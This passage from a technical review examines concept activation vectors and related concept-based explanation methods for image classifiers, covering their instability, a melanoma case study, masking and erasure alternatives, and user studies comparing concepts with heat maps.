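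One reason is that the calculation between two layers isn't linear. Suppose a unit in the later layer computes ReLU(*a* − 2), where *a* is an activation in the earlier one. Raising *a* from 3 to 4 raises the later unit by 1, but raising *a* from 0 to 1 does nothing. So no fixed step in the later layer has the same effect as this step in the earlier one for every picture. Nicolson and colleagues prove that an exact match requires the function between the layers to be linear, apart from a component that repeats at intervals of exactly one CAV. They consider this unlikely in a real network. When they searched for the best match to a stripes CAV in ResNet-50, some error always remained. The ordinary CAVs in the two layers are still related, since they matched better than random ones did.

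To see how often layers contradict each other, Nicolson and colleagues took the share *p* of layers in which a score lies above the average for random CAVs, and computed

consistency = |2*p* − 1|

With four layers, this measure is 1 if all of them agree, 0.5 if three do, and 0 if they split evenly. The mean was 0.841 for Elements and 0.868 for a selection of six ImageNet classes and 16 concepts. Only 5.5 per cent of the values for Elements and 2.1 per cent of those for ImageNet were even splits, but 23 and 14 per cent were 0.5 or lower, which means that at least a quarter of the layers disagreed with the rest. Someone who tests only one layer therefore has a fair chance of reporting a result that other layers contradict.

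### Stripes on the left

In a convolutional layer, a CAV has separate weights for each position. If all the example pictures have stripes on the left, the weights for the right-hand side may be close to zero. The score then leaves out almost everything the right-hand side contributes to the logit.

Users can check for this by reshaping the CAV to match the layer and computing the length of its weights at each position. Nicolson and colleagues draw these lengths as a map. The map was even on average when stripes or colours could appear anywhere in the examples, but the weights were concentrated in one part of the picture when they restricted a concept to that part.

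They also used this dependence to test whether a concept's position matters to the model. For the class "striped triangles on the left", a CAV made from stripes on the left scored high, while one made from stripes on the right often did no better than a random CAV. The general CAV for stripes also scored high, so testing it alone would not have shown that position matters.

### A melanoma classifier

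Researchers had already used CAVs to study skin cancer diagnosis, but on a dataset that isn't public. Nicolson and colleagues therefore trained their own ResNet50 to tell melanoma from other skin lesions in ISIC 2019, a public dataset. The model scores a melanoma higher than a harmless lesion 91 per cent of the time.

Twelve of their concepts were clinical signs, such as regular or irregular streaks, which experts had labelled in another set of pictures. The team labelled three more that have no medical meaning but that a classifier might use as shortcuts: a ruler in the picture, dark corners left by a round aperture, and dark borders. They used 70 pictures for each concept and trained each CAV 30 times.

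| Concepts | Negative examples | Accuracy of the CAVs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clinical signs | Random pictures | 50–65% |
| Clinical signs | Pictures that experts labelled as lacking the sign | 60–75% |
| Rulers, dark corners, dark borders | Random pictures | 80–90% |

Atypical and irregular clinical signs scored high for melanoma, as a dermatologist would expect, and many of the scores agreed across layers. But with random negatives, some CAVs were barely better than guessing (50 per cent accuracy) at recognising the sign they were named after, and their scores looked much like those of the more accurate CAVs. The significance test doesn't rule out such CAVs, because a direction can have a consistent effect on the logit whatever it stands for.

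Using pictures that lack the sign as negatives raised the accuracy, but CAVs with opposite meanings were now often the most similar. For example, the CAV for regular blood vessels had a similarity of 0.11 with the one for irregular blood vessels, and zero or less with every other concept. Nicolson and colleagues suspect this is because both CAVs had the same negative examples.

A hypothetical layer has three units, one each for visible, regular and irregular vessels. Its average activations are (2, 1, 0) for pictures with regular vessels, (2, 0, 1) for those with irregular vessels and (0, 0, 0) for those without visible vessels. Subtracting the last average from each of the others gives two directions with a cosine similarity of 0.8, because both mostly represent whether vessels are visible. Subtracting the irregular average from the regular one would cancel this shared part.

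Nicolson and colleagues conclude that neither set of clinical CAVs can give meaningful scores. The CAVs for the three shortcuts were better, but their scores were mostly inconclusive. The ruler seemed to count towards melanoma in one layer and against it in a later one, and the CAVs for the two layers differed in accuracy by less than one percentage point, so there was no good reason to prefer either. The evidence that dark corners matter was weak. For dark borders, the map of weights was strongest along the top, so the team flipped the example pictures at random. This made the CAVs more accurate and gave significant scores in more layers, although the map remained lopsided.

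These results don't establish that the classifier works like a dermatologist or that it ignores rulers. The low accuracy for clinical signs doesn't prove that the network fails to represent them, since 70 pictures may be too few or a flat boundary may not fit the concept. The results are useful for suggesting a few things to test without CAVs. For example, one could crop out the dark corners or paint over the rulers and see whether the predicted probability of melanoma changes.

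### Why more random pictures may not steady the score

Each new draw of random negatives gives a slightly different CAV. In *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, Wenkmann and Garreau prove that, under mild conditions and with the concept examples held fixed, the variance of a CAV falls as 1/*N*, where *N* is the number of random examples. The variance of each picture's sensitivity falls at the same rate. They found roughly this pattern in models for images, tables, text, and images combined with text.

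The TCAV score doesn't follow the pattern, because it counts only the signs of the sensitivities. Suppose that the sensitivity of a picture varies from draw to draw with a standard deviation of 0.4/√*N*. This is the chance that the picture counts as positive:

| True sensitivity | *N* = 100 | *N* = 400 | *N* = 1,600 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| −0.02 | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0.02 |
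| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

If the true sensitivity is exactly zero, the result is equally likely to go either way, however many pictures one adds. An exact zero is unlikely in a real network, but sensitivities very close to zero behave the same way for any practical *N*. In most of the experiments, which used up to 300 random examples, the variance of the score stayed about constant while the variance of the CAV kept falling.

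A modest change in the CAV can change the score for the five zebra images. Suppose a different set of random pictures gives a CAV of (0.8, 0.6) instead of (0.6, 0.8), a direction about 16 degrees away. The sensitivity of image 4 then changes from −0.02 to 0.02, and the score rises from 0.8 to 1.0.

The smooth vote that Schnoor, Said and colleagues propose in *α-TCAV*, Φ(*α* × sensitivity), softens the jump:

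| Vote | CAV (0.6, 0.8) | CAV (0.8, 0.6) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sign only | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Smooth, *α* = 10 | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| Smooth, *α* = 1 | 0.64 | 0.67 |

With *α* = 1 the score hardly changes, but it looks weak even for a concept whose sensitivity is positive in nearly every image, because such a small *α* pulls all the votes towards 0.5. Schnoor, Said and colleagues therefore suggest choosing *α* separately for each image, setting it to 1 divided by the standard deviation of that image's sensitivity across draws. If the noise follows a normal distribution and neither sign is more likely beforehand, each vote is the probability that the true sensitivity is positive. An image with a measured sensitivity of −0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.04 would get a vote of Φ(−0.5), or 0.31.

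The two teams give different advice about how to use a fixed number of random pictures. Wenkmann and Garreau recommend dividing them into several modest sets and averaging the scores, because the variance of an average over *s* runs falls as 1/*s*. Schnoor, Said and colleagues recommend training one CAV on all the pictures and using the smooth vote.

In the table of chances, an image with a true sensitivity of −0.02 has a 0.16 chance of counting as positive when the 400 random pictures form a single set. Dividing the pictures into four sets of 100 raises its average vote to 0.31. The divided test therefore steadies the score partly by using noisier CAVs, which push the votes of borderline images towards 0.5. The smooth vote can reproduce that average from one CAV with no more variance, at least if the noise is normal, so it seems the better choice for anyone who can estimate the standard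 deviations. Repeated runs remain sensible for users who keep the ordinary count.

None of this helps with entanglement. In the invented red-triangle example, more pictures of the same kind would only estimate the same mixed direction more precisely.

### The same stripes with different negatives

Users often give little thought to the negative examples, although they determine the CAV as much as the positive ones do. This is easiest to see when the CAV is a difference of averages. The striped pictures in the zebra example averaged (4, 5) and the random ones (1, 1). Keeping the striped pictures and changing only the negatives gives:

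| Average of the negatives | Difference | CAV | TCAV score for the zebras |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 1) | (3, 4) | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.8 |
| (0, 2) | (4, 3) | (0.8, 0.6) | 1.0 |
| (4, 1) | (0, 4) | (0, 1) | 0.4 |

All three rows use the same network and zebra images. Negatives like those in the last row might come from a collection with many other regular patterns, which activate the first unit as strongly as stripes do.

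Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025), in *Concept Activation Vectors*, tested the worst case by searching for CAVs that would push the sensitivities of chosen classes towards whatever sign they wanted. They were able to shift the scores of a ResNet-18. They worked directly with the network's hidden layer, so someone who wanted to rig a published score would still have to find pictures that produce the required direction. But the attack shows that the score is only as trustworthy as the choice of examples, so reports should describe that choice in full.

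Even probe datasets chosen in good faith can lead to very different explanations, as Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) found in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*. They conclude that an explanation may not hold beyond the dataset that produced it. The labels can also be wrong. In *Hide and Seek*, Tokas, Nair and colleagues (2026) inspected a widely available version of Broden, a standard collection of concept examples, and rejected 27 of its 170 concepts, including "apron", "clock" and "eye", because of mislabelled pictures.

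Ramaswamy and colleagues also found that concepts are often harder to learn than the classes they are supposed to explain. That makes the explanation suspect, because a network is unlikely to recognise a class through a concept that is harder to learn. The melanoma classifier is an example, as it ranked lesions well while the CAVs for most clinical signs were poor. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using only concepts that are easy to learn.

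Their studies with people also showed that explanations became much less useful with more than 32 concepts, whereas existing methods use hundreds or even thousands. This limit makes entanglement harder to deal with. To check whether "red" really means red, a user has to add triangles, squares, blue and green, and each of those has related concepts too. A program can compare hundreds of CAVs, but someone then has to decide which few to show.

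### Which remedy for which fault

| Remedy | Fault it addresses | What can still go wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CAVs in several layers | A result that holds in only one layer | Every layer may mix the same concepts |
| Comparing related CAVs, balancing the examples | Entanglement | The user may not think of the other concept |
| Maps of the CAV's weights | Dependence on position | The concept may still be mixed with another |
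| Difference of averages, more negatives | Random variation in the CAV | The examples may be badly chosen |
| Smooth votes | Jumps when a sensitivity is near zero | The CAV may have the wrong meaning |
| Curved boundaries | Concepts that a flat boundary can't separate | The examples may share something else |
| Masking the concept in the image | Relying on a derivative instead of a real change | Masking may remove other concepts too |
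| Erasing the concept from the layer | The same, and concepts that can replace each other | The edited activations may be unnatural |

Several formulas for the CAV give nearly the same direction. FastCAV subtracts the average of all the examples from the average of the positive ones. Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues show that this gives the same direction as the difference between the positive and negative averages. With equal numbers of positive and negative examples, a strongly regularised ridge regression (a linear fit that penalises large weights) gives almost the same direction. The choice between these methods therefore depends mainly on computing time. Wenkmann and Garreau cite a measurement in which the difference of averages was about 46 times faster than their main alternative, logistic regression.

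Curved boundaries are meant for concepts that no single direction can describe, since a concept may occupy two separate regions of a layer or form a ring. Concept activation regions, one of the non-linear methods that Wenkmann and Garreau review, enclose the concept in a region of any shape. This might help with clinical signs that a flat boundary separates poorly. But a more flexible boundary can also fit whatever else the examples have in common, so it doesn't solve entanglement.

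### Masking the concept

The most direct alternative is to remove the concept and measure how the prediction changes. *Hide and Seek* does this by hiding parts of the picture. A user types a concept such as "smiling", and SigLIP, a network that represents images and text in the same space, finds the 50 pictures that match it best. The method divides each picture into patches and hides those that match the word unusually well, about 7 per cent of them. The concept's attribution is the average drop in predicted probability across the pictures, divided by the standard deviation of the drop. The method doesn't need access to hidden layers, so it also works on networks offered only as a service.

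Tokas and colleagues compared these rankings with the effects of hiding concepts they had outlined separately. For face photographs, the rank correlation was 0.42 to 0.62 across three networks, against 0.19 to 0.32 for TCAV. For everyday scenes, it was 0.26 to 0.34, against 0.03 to 0.12. The comparison favours their method, because the method and the reference values both rely on hiding parts of the picture.

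They therefore ran another test, adding a coloured block for each class to a growing share of the training pictures. As a network comes to depend on the block, the attributions of real concepts should shrink. The attributions from *Hide and Seek* did, with correlations of 0.85 and 0.82 on the two datasets, while TCAV showed no significant relation on either dataset. This is better evidence, although a TCAV score is a share of images and isn't designed to shrink in proportion to a concept's effect.

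Masking doesn't automatically separate red from triangles, because a black patch over a red triangle removes both its colour and its shape. *Hide and Seek* can alter a region in seven ways, one of which replaces each colour with its opposite and would leave a blue-green triangle. The method picks whichever alteration best matches the concept according to SigLIP, so a correct answer depends on whether SigLIP can distinguish red from triangles. Tokas and colleagues warn that SigLIP sometimes represents different concepts in similar ways. They also point out that concepts without a location in the picture, such as lighting, can't be masked.

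The choice of pictures still matters. For one network, the correlation on faces fell from 0.62 to 0.46 when the pictures came from a collection cropped so tightly that hats, necklaces and bald heads were often outside the frame.

### Erasing the concept from a hidden layer

Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, remove concepts from the activations and then run the rest of the network. They look for two kinds of small concept sets: contrastive sets, which change the prediction when all their concepts are removed, and abductive sets, which preserve the prediction when only their concepts are kept. Every concept in a set must be necessary for that effect.

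Testing concepts in sets matters when one concept can stand in for another. If a network can recognize a zebra by either its mane or its stripes, erasing one of them may change the output little, so testing each concept alone would make both seem unnecessary. Searching over pairs shows that the network needs at least one of them.

The difficulty is to erase one concept without damaging others. Return to the layer with units for red and triangles, and suppose a picture's activations are (1, 1). The simplest method subtracts whatever lies along the mixed CAV for red, (0.8, 0.6). The dot product is 1.4, so the result is

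(1, 1) − 1.4 × (0.8, 0.6) = (−0.12, 0.16)

The triangle unit drops from 1 to 0.16. A logit that depends only on triangles drops with it, and red looks essential.

Canizales and colleagues propose a method that sets the erased concept's dot product to zero and preserves those of the other listed concepts. If "triangle" is listed, with the direction (0, 1), the result is (−0.75, 1), and the logit correctly stays the same. But this works only if the user thought to list triangles. It also gives the red unit a value of −0.75, which a ReLU could never produce and which might affect later layers unpredictably.

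They also tried two existing methods, LEACE and SPLiCE. LEACE makes the smallest change that prevents any linear classifier from detecting the concept. If red and triangles often appear together in its training examples, removing all linearly detectable information about red must also alter the triangle unit. SPLiCE reconstructs the activations from a few concepts and leaves out the unwanted one. For VGG19, an older image classifier, the reconstruction often changed the prediction even before the concept was removed, so the team dropped SPLiCE for that network.

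With vocabularies of 150 to 300 concepts, the number of possible sets is enormous. Canizales and colleagues keep the search manageable by assuming that restoring a concept never turns the network away from its original prediction. Their experiments support this assumption, but it can fail when the restored concept counts against the predicted class. Single images often had hundreds of sets, but for most groups of images they studied in detail, such as correctly classified cars, ten or fewer sets covered every image.

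Some of these sets were sensible. "Harbour" alone could preserve the prediction "ship", and "forest" could preserve "deer", which suggests that the networks rely on the surroundings. Others were strange, as when CLIP, another network that connects images with text, classified satellite pictures as "annual crop" and the most common explanations included "fairy" and "coal". Canizales and colleagues treat irrelevant concepts as a sign of spurious reasoning. However, they take the directions from CLIP's representation of words, and a direction labelled "fairy" may also respond to something in fields. Erasing it would then change the prediction for reasons unrelated to fairies. A sensible first check would be to look at the satellite pictures that score highest along that direction.

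## Tests with people: are concepts more useful than heat maps?

A person can like an explanation, name what it shows, use it to predict the model's answers, or use it to find a fault in the model. An explanation that is good for one of these may be useless for another. The evidence for concepts is strongest for naming, because people recognise learned directions more easily than a network's own units. CRAFT helped people predict the model's answers better than every heat map in one experiment, but when another team reran the test, people did no better with CRAFT than with no explanation. Neither concepts nor heat maps have reliably helped people find faults that nobody had pointed out in advance.

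### Liking an explanation

Ratings are hard to interpret. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students with at least a year's experience in computer vision each rated 60 gradient maps on whether the map gave enough information to understand the network's decision, and whether it made them trust the classification. These questions have no correct answers, so a student could give a map the highest rating without being able to predict what the network would do with the next picture.

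Researchers also ask people to rate concepts. *LLEXICORP* (2025) describes a network's concepts in words and highlights them in the picture. People agreed with the highlighted areas in only 61 per cent of responses. Where they accepted both the visual pattern and the area, they called the explanation useful in 89 per cent of responses. People's opinion of a concept therefore depended a good deal on the accompanying heat map. None of these ratings compare concepts with heat maps, and even a clear preference for one would not show that people understood the model better.

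### Naming what it shows

Fel and colleagues tested whether people could recognise CRAFT's concepts. They showed sets of five image crops from one class to 36 machine learning experts and 37 lay people. Four crops in each set shared a concept, and the fifth came from a different one. The experts found the odd one out 70 per cent of the time and the lay people 61 per cent, where guessing would give 20 per cent. When the crops came from sub-concepts in an earlier layer, the figures rose to 75 and 67 per cent, but the improvement was statistically significant only for the lay people.

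People can also overestimate how well they recognise a concept. In the 58-person study of ConEx, Elisha and colleagues counted 70 per cent of ConEx's concepts as recognisable, 62 per cent of MCD's and 50 per cent of ACE's. But participants were much worse at matching MCD's concepts to the right regions than at matching ACE's.

*Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2024) compared learned directions with single units in a larger experiment, with 481 people recruited online. It adapted the task of Borowski and colleagues, in which participants study nine strongly activating pictures and nine contrasting ones, then choose which of two new pictures belongs with the first nine. Each person worked with only units or only directions.

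The study used 80 units from 43 layers of ResNet50 and 80 from 11 layers of VGG16. To find a matching direction for each unit, the team took the 300 pictures that activated it most and used CRAFT to factorise the layer's activations for those pictures into ten directions. They kept the direction that was most often the strongest.

| Network | Contrasting pictures | Correct with single units | Correct with learned directions |
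| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet50 | Any category | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| ResNet50 | Similar categories | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| VGG16 | Similar categories | 77.1% | 81.5% |

All three differences were statistically significant. A known flaw in such trials is that people can sometimes choose correctly by comparing the categories of the pictures, without seeing the pattern. To address this, the second experiment used contrasting pictures from the same or related categories as the strongly activating ones. The researchers looked through the trials and concluded that this had only partly worked. The third experiment applied the same control to VGG16 to compare the two networks.

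People recognised directions from later layers more easily (the correlation with depth was 0.35 for ResNet50 and 0.38 for VGG16), but single units showed no clear trend. ResNet50 and VGG16 seemed equally easy to interpret when participants saw units, but ResNet50 was easier when they saw directions. Earlier rankings of networks, including those by Zimmermann and colleagues, used only units.

These are gains of four to nine percentage points over units that people already recognised more than three quarters of the time. The procedure may also favour directions somewhat, since each direction was picked from ten candidates and the units were not. The researchers did check that the directions influenced the networks' logits at least as much as the units did. The results support learned directions over single units as a vocabulary for explanations, but they don't show whether that vocabulary is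 more useful than a heat map, because the study had no heat-map condition and nobody had to predict a network's output. The study also tested only NMF, not sparse autoencoders.

### Predicting the model's answers

If an explanation teaches people something about a model, they should be able to predict what the model will do. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) tested explanations this way in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*. Participants study five pictures, each with the model's answer and an explanation. They then see seven new pictures without explanations and predict the model's answers. They do this three times and can look back at the examples they studied.

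Hiding the explanation during the prediction stage keeps people from using it to guess the answers without learning how the model works. They could do that with a map like the one Jacovi and Goldberg imagined, which highlights punctuation whenever the model is wrong. In this test, they have to learn a rule from the examples and apply it to new pictures.

The team recruited 1,150 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, and 723 passed the checks, about 30 for each combination of task and explanation. Some participants saw no explanation. Others saw a control map that marked visually striking parts of the picture and had nothing to do with the network, in case any coloured overlay made people pay more attention. The rest saw maps from one of six methods: plain gradients, gradient times input, integrated gradients, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, or occlusion, which covers parts of the picture and records how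 much the output changes.

There were three tasks, each with two possible answers:

- In the husky and wolf task, the network relied on the background, such as snow or grass. Half of its answers were wrong, so anyone who simply named the animal would score 50 per cent.
- In the leaf task, the network distinguished two plant families that people can't tell apart by the shape of the leaf. Participants had to notice details such as the veins or the edge.
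- In the fox task, ResNet50 distinguished kit foxes from red foxes. Half of its answers were again wrong, and the aim was to understand its mistakes.

The researchers summarise the results as a utility score:

utility = average accuracy with the explanation / average accuracy without one

For huskies and wolves, people with Grad-CAM maps predicted 77.6, 85.7 and 84.1 per cent of the answers correctly in the three rounds, an average of 82.5. People without explanations averaged 61.6 per cent, so the utility of Grad-CAM was 82.5/61.6, or 1.34.

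Fel and colleagues later ran the same test on CRAFT and ACE. They tested CRAFT in two forms, one with only the crops that illustrate each concept and one that also included a heat map for each concept.

| Explanation | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Kit fox or red fox |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Control map | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
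| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| ACE | 1.15 | 1.05 | 0.78 |
| CRAFT, concepts only | 1.38 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| CRAFT, concepts and maps | 1.53 | 1.15 | 0.87 |

Heat maps did much better here than in the caption experiment by Kim and colleagues, where people identified the more important cue 52 per cent of the time. For huskies and wolves, Grad-CAM, occlusion and SmoothGrad were significantly better than no explanation. For leaves, the significant improvements came from gradients, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients. This makes sense, because a coarse map can show that a network uses the snow, but a finer one is needed to show that it uses the veins of a leaf. The control maps didn't help, so the benefit came from what the real maps showed.

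Colin, Fel and colleagues measured the faithfulness of heat maps with the usual deletion test and found that more faithful maps were not more useful to people. If anything, the methods with the best scores helped people least. This is a problem for a field that ranks its methods mainly by such tests, though the deletion test itself has faults.

### The fox task

No heat map helped with the foxes. Colin, Fel and colleagues found that the fox maps were about as faithful and as complicated as the maps for the other tasks, so neither property seemed to explain the failure. They then measured how similar the highlighted regions of the two classes looked. Heat maps were less useful when these regions looked more alike, and the regions looked most alike for the foxes. A map that marks the ears of both kinds of fox can't show how the network tells them apart. The researchers concluded that explanations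 may have to show "what" as well as "where".

Concepts didn't help most with the foxes, although this familiar argument for them implies that they should have. People who saw no explanation averaged 60 per cent, compared with 52 per cent for those who saw CRAFT's concepts and maps and 47 per cent for those who saw ACE's concepts. CRAFT did best on huskies and wolves, where Grad-CAM had already raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points.

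The argument may still be right. CRAFT's concepts for the two foxes may have looked too similar, or the network's mistakes may have followed no rule that a person could learn from 15 examples. The evidence from similarity was also weak, because it came from only three tasks that differed in many other ways. But the fox result means that the failure of heat maps on this task is not evidence for concepts.

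CRAFT's success with the wolves depended largely on combining concepts with heat maps. With concepts alone, people averaged 84.8 per cent, only slightly more than the 82.5 per cent with Grad-CAM. Adding a heat map for each concept raised the average to 94.5 per cent, as one would expect if people need both "what" and "where". For leaves, CRAFT's lead over the best heat map was only about 1.1 percentage points. With some 30 people giving 21 answers each, chance could easily produce that difference.

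Several researchers worked on both the test and CRAFT. The scores for heat maps and for no explanation are identical in the two papers, so Fel and colleagues apparently compared new participants with the earlier ones instead of recruiting everyone at once.

### A rerun by another team

In *VisionLogic*, Geng, Jiang and colleagues (2025) repeated the test with 465 people. The original leaf pictures were no longer available, so they replaced that task with one on otters and beavers. They compared ACE and CRAFT with their own method, which selects the few units in the last hidden layer whose contributions are enough to reproduce the network's answer. For each unit, the method looks for a region that switches the unit off when blurred, and draws boxes around it.

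| Explanation | Husky or wolf | Otter or beaver | Kit fox or red fox |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Control map | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| ACE | 1.01 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| CRAFT | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| VisionLogic | 1.25 | 1.10 | 0.98 |

CRAFT's utility for huskies and wolves fell from 1.53 to 0.89, and it did not differ significantly from no explanation in any task. VisionLogic was significantly better than everything else on huskies and wolves. On otters and beavers it beat ACE and CRAFT, but its lead over no explanation was not significant. No differences were significant on the foxes.

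One possible reason CRAFT did so much worse is the display. To treat all the methods alike, Geng and colleagues presented ACE and CRAFT as boxes too. A box around the snow on both sides of a wolf also contains the wolf, so this format may have hidden what CRAFT's maps had made clear. The tasks also differed from the original ones. Without any explanation, people predicted 86 per cent of the fox answers, compared with 60 per cent in the earlier experiment, so there was little room for improvement.

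In each of these comparisons of concept methods, the team that ran the test found that its own method did best. This could happen without either team doing anything wrong, because researchers know best how to present their own explanations. But until someone with no method of their own repeats the test with CRAFT's original display, CRAFT's score of 1.53 is weak evidence that concepts help people predict what a model will do. The rerun also doesn't show how concepts compare with heat maps, because its only heat maps were the control maps.

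The statistics in the earlier studies should also be treated with some caution, because the tests they used assume normally distributed scores. Geng and colleagues checked this assumption on their own data and found that it failed because many participants scored close to 100 per cent, so they used tests that don't require it.

### Other ways to test prediction

*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) concerns a different kind of model, the concept bottleneck, which first predicts which concepts are present and then computes its answer from them. A user can therefore intervene by changing a concept and watch the answer change. Participants intervened less when they also had heat maps. The paper's interpretation is that the maps gave them enough insight, but they may simply have become less curious. In the experiment with lay people, participants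 recalled the concepts better by the end, and nearly three quarters of their interventions on accurate models switched a concept between present and absent. Participants also reported giving little weight to the model's predictions, so learning about a model didn't necessarily make them rely on it.

Experiments with people take time and money, although Colin, Fel and colleagues put the cost at only about $50 per method and task. Some researchers now use language models in place of participants. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that these models can bypass the explanations. A language model could predict the answers from prior knowledge of how classifiers tend to behave, without using the concepts it is shown, and its success would then not be evidence that the concepts help.

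### Finding a planted shortcut

People who can predict a model's answers may still miss its faults. Researchers test this directly by planting a fault and seeing whether users find it.

Adebayo and colleagues created faults of this kind when they added the tags, stripes and blurred backgrounds to X-rays of hands, and they did the same with X-rays of knees and photographs of dogs. To confirm that a network had learned the shortcut, they added the cue to pictures that the network had assigned to other classes and counted how many switched to the class that had carried the cue in training. They called a network faulty if more than 85 per cent switched, and normal if fewer than 10 per cent switched, whatever the cue and class.

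Besides heat maps and TCAV, they tested a ranking of training examples. It orders the examples by the estimated change in the model's error on a new picture if each example counted for more, with the most influential first. For a faulty network and a tagged X-ray, the ranking contained more tagged examples. A user might notice this, but would have to choose a tagged X-ray to begin with. The top examples also tended to come from the same class as the new picture, which could make a faulty network look sensible.

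Heat maps highlighted the tag, but they did so even when the network didn't rely on it. The researchers used the structural similarity index to compare each map with an ideal one that marked only the tag. For tagged dog photographs, gradient maps scored 0.71 when the network relied on the tag and 0.76 when it didn't, so a user who saw the tag highlighted would have learned almost nothing about the network. Integrated gradients did better on the hand X-rays, scoring 0.67 for faulty networks and 0.46 for normal ones, but the scores on the dog photographs were again nearly equal.

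The researchers then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use. The answers ran from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some participants had a warning about possible shortcuts. These are the median answers:

| What participants saw | Normal, no warning | Faulty, no warning | Normal, warning | Faulty, warning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
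| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Ranked training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Only people who had TCAV scores and a warning rejected the faulty network, with a median rating of 2 on a five-point scale. These medians are coarse, and they don't show that TCAV users were better at telling the faulty network from the normal one. With or without a warning, the medians for TCAV and SmoothGrad were both one point lower for the faulty network than for the normal one. The warning also made TCAV users more sceptical of the normal network.

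Whether someone recommends a model is also an indirect measure of whether they have found a fault in it. In pilot studies for another experiment, reported in *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues, 2022), people called a model fit for use even when they knew it was biased.

### When nobody knows which concept to name

TCAV tests each concept separately. If the user doesn't test for the tag, the scores for other concepts may give no hint of it. Suppose that the logit for one age group depends on the wrist, *w*, and in a faulty network also on a tag, *t*:

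| Network | Logit | Sensitivity to the wrist | Sensitivity to the tag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normal | 2*w* | 2 | 0 |
| Faulty | 2*w* + 5*t* | 2 | 5 |

The wrist gets a TCAV score of 1 in both networks, so a user who tests only the wrist can't tell them apart. In a real network, the tag might reduce the sensitivity to the wrist by making the wrist less necessary. But in the experiment with hand X-rays, the tag marked only one of five age groups, and the network still needed the bones to distinguish the other four. This may be why the six medical concepts that Adebayo and colleagues tested, all regions of the hand and wrist that a radiologist would inspect, did not reveal which networks were faulty.

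With automatic methods such as ACE and CRAFT, nobody has to name a concept beforehand, but the method still has to find it and a person still has to recognise it. Adebayo and colleagues expect ACE to find the tag, which it can cut out as a separate piece of the picture, but not the blurred background. CRAFT uses random crops, so it doesn't depend on cutting out the right piece, but a person looking at blurred crops might think the photograph was simply bad.

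The wolf task is the best evidence that automatic concepts can reveal an unnamed shortcut. Fel and colleagues asked participants to work out the network's rule for themselves, and the high accuracy with CRAFT suggests that most noticed the background. But snow and grass are large and easy to see, and Geng and colleagues did not replicate the result when they reran the test.

Sixt and colleagues set 240 people a harder task. They created pictures of two imaginary animals, Peeky and Stretchy, each made of eight blocks. The animals differ in the position of their legs, and the researchers also made colour and block shape correlate with the species. Participants had to say which properties the network relied on. The researchers knew which ones it used because they could change one property at a time. Changing the legs reversed the network's answer for 42 per cent of pictures, compared with 7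 per cent for colour and 4 per cent for block shape.

One group saw concepts from a matrix factorisation like the one in ICE. Another saw rows of pictures, each row showing one animal changing step by step in a way that altered the network's output. A third saw only 50 pictures sorted into five columns, from "very certain" Peeky to "very certain" Stretchy, with no explanation in the usual sense. People with the sorted pictures did better than people with the concepts. People with the altered pictures did about as well overall as those with the sorted ones, and better on some properties.

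The test was hard for this kind of concept. The display showed each concept as highlighted regions in five example pictures, but a block's colour and shape occupy the same region, so the highlighting couldn't show which one the concept represented. Critics find the same weakness in heat maps. The concepts also correlated only weakly with the network's output, at 0.21 to 0.34. Sixt and colleagues left out heat maps because they had designed the pictures partly to defeat them, so we can't use their experiment to rank the two approaches. It does show that an explanation should have to outperform a well-arranged set of ordinary pictures.

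In other experiments too, example pictures helped people at least as much as explanation methods did. People learned more about GoogLeNet's channels from photographs than from feature visualisations. Adebayo and colleagues also cite a large study by Nguyen and colleagues in which heat maps were no more effective than showing people the most similar training pictures.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) reports more encouraging results on unknown shortcuts. It compares explanations for faulty networks with those for normal ones and concludes that some methods may reveal the difference. This comparison is useful for ranking methods, but someone judging a single network usually has no normal copy to compare it with.

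### From finding a shortcut to removing it

Concepts can also help repair a network. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) compared five ways of correcting image classifiers that had learned a shortcut. Two use a CAV for the shortcut. P-ClArC removes that direction from the activations, and RR-ClArC penalises the network for being sensitive to it. Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) adds altered training pictures in which the shortcut no longer predicts the class. The other two methods don't use explanations. Group DRO gives more weight to the group of pictures on which the network does worst, and DFR retrains the network's last layer on a small balanced set.

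Delzer and Bender deliberately made the conditions difficult, with little data and a shortcut that almost always matched the label. The methods based on explanations generally did better than the others, and CFKD was the most consistent. Bender helped develop CFKD, so an independent comparison would be useful.

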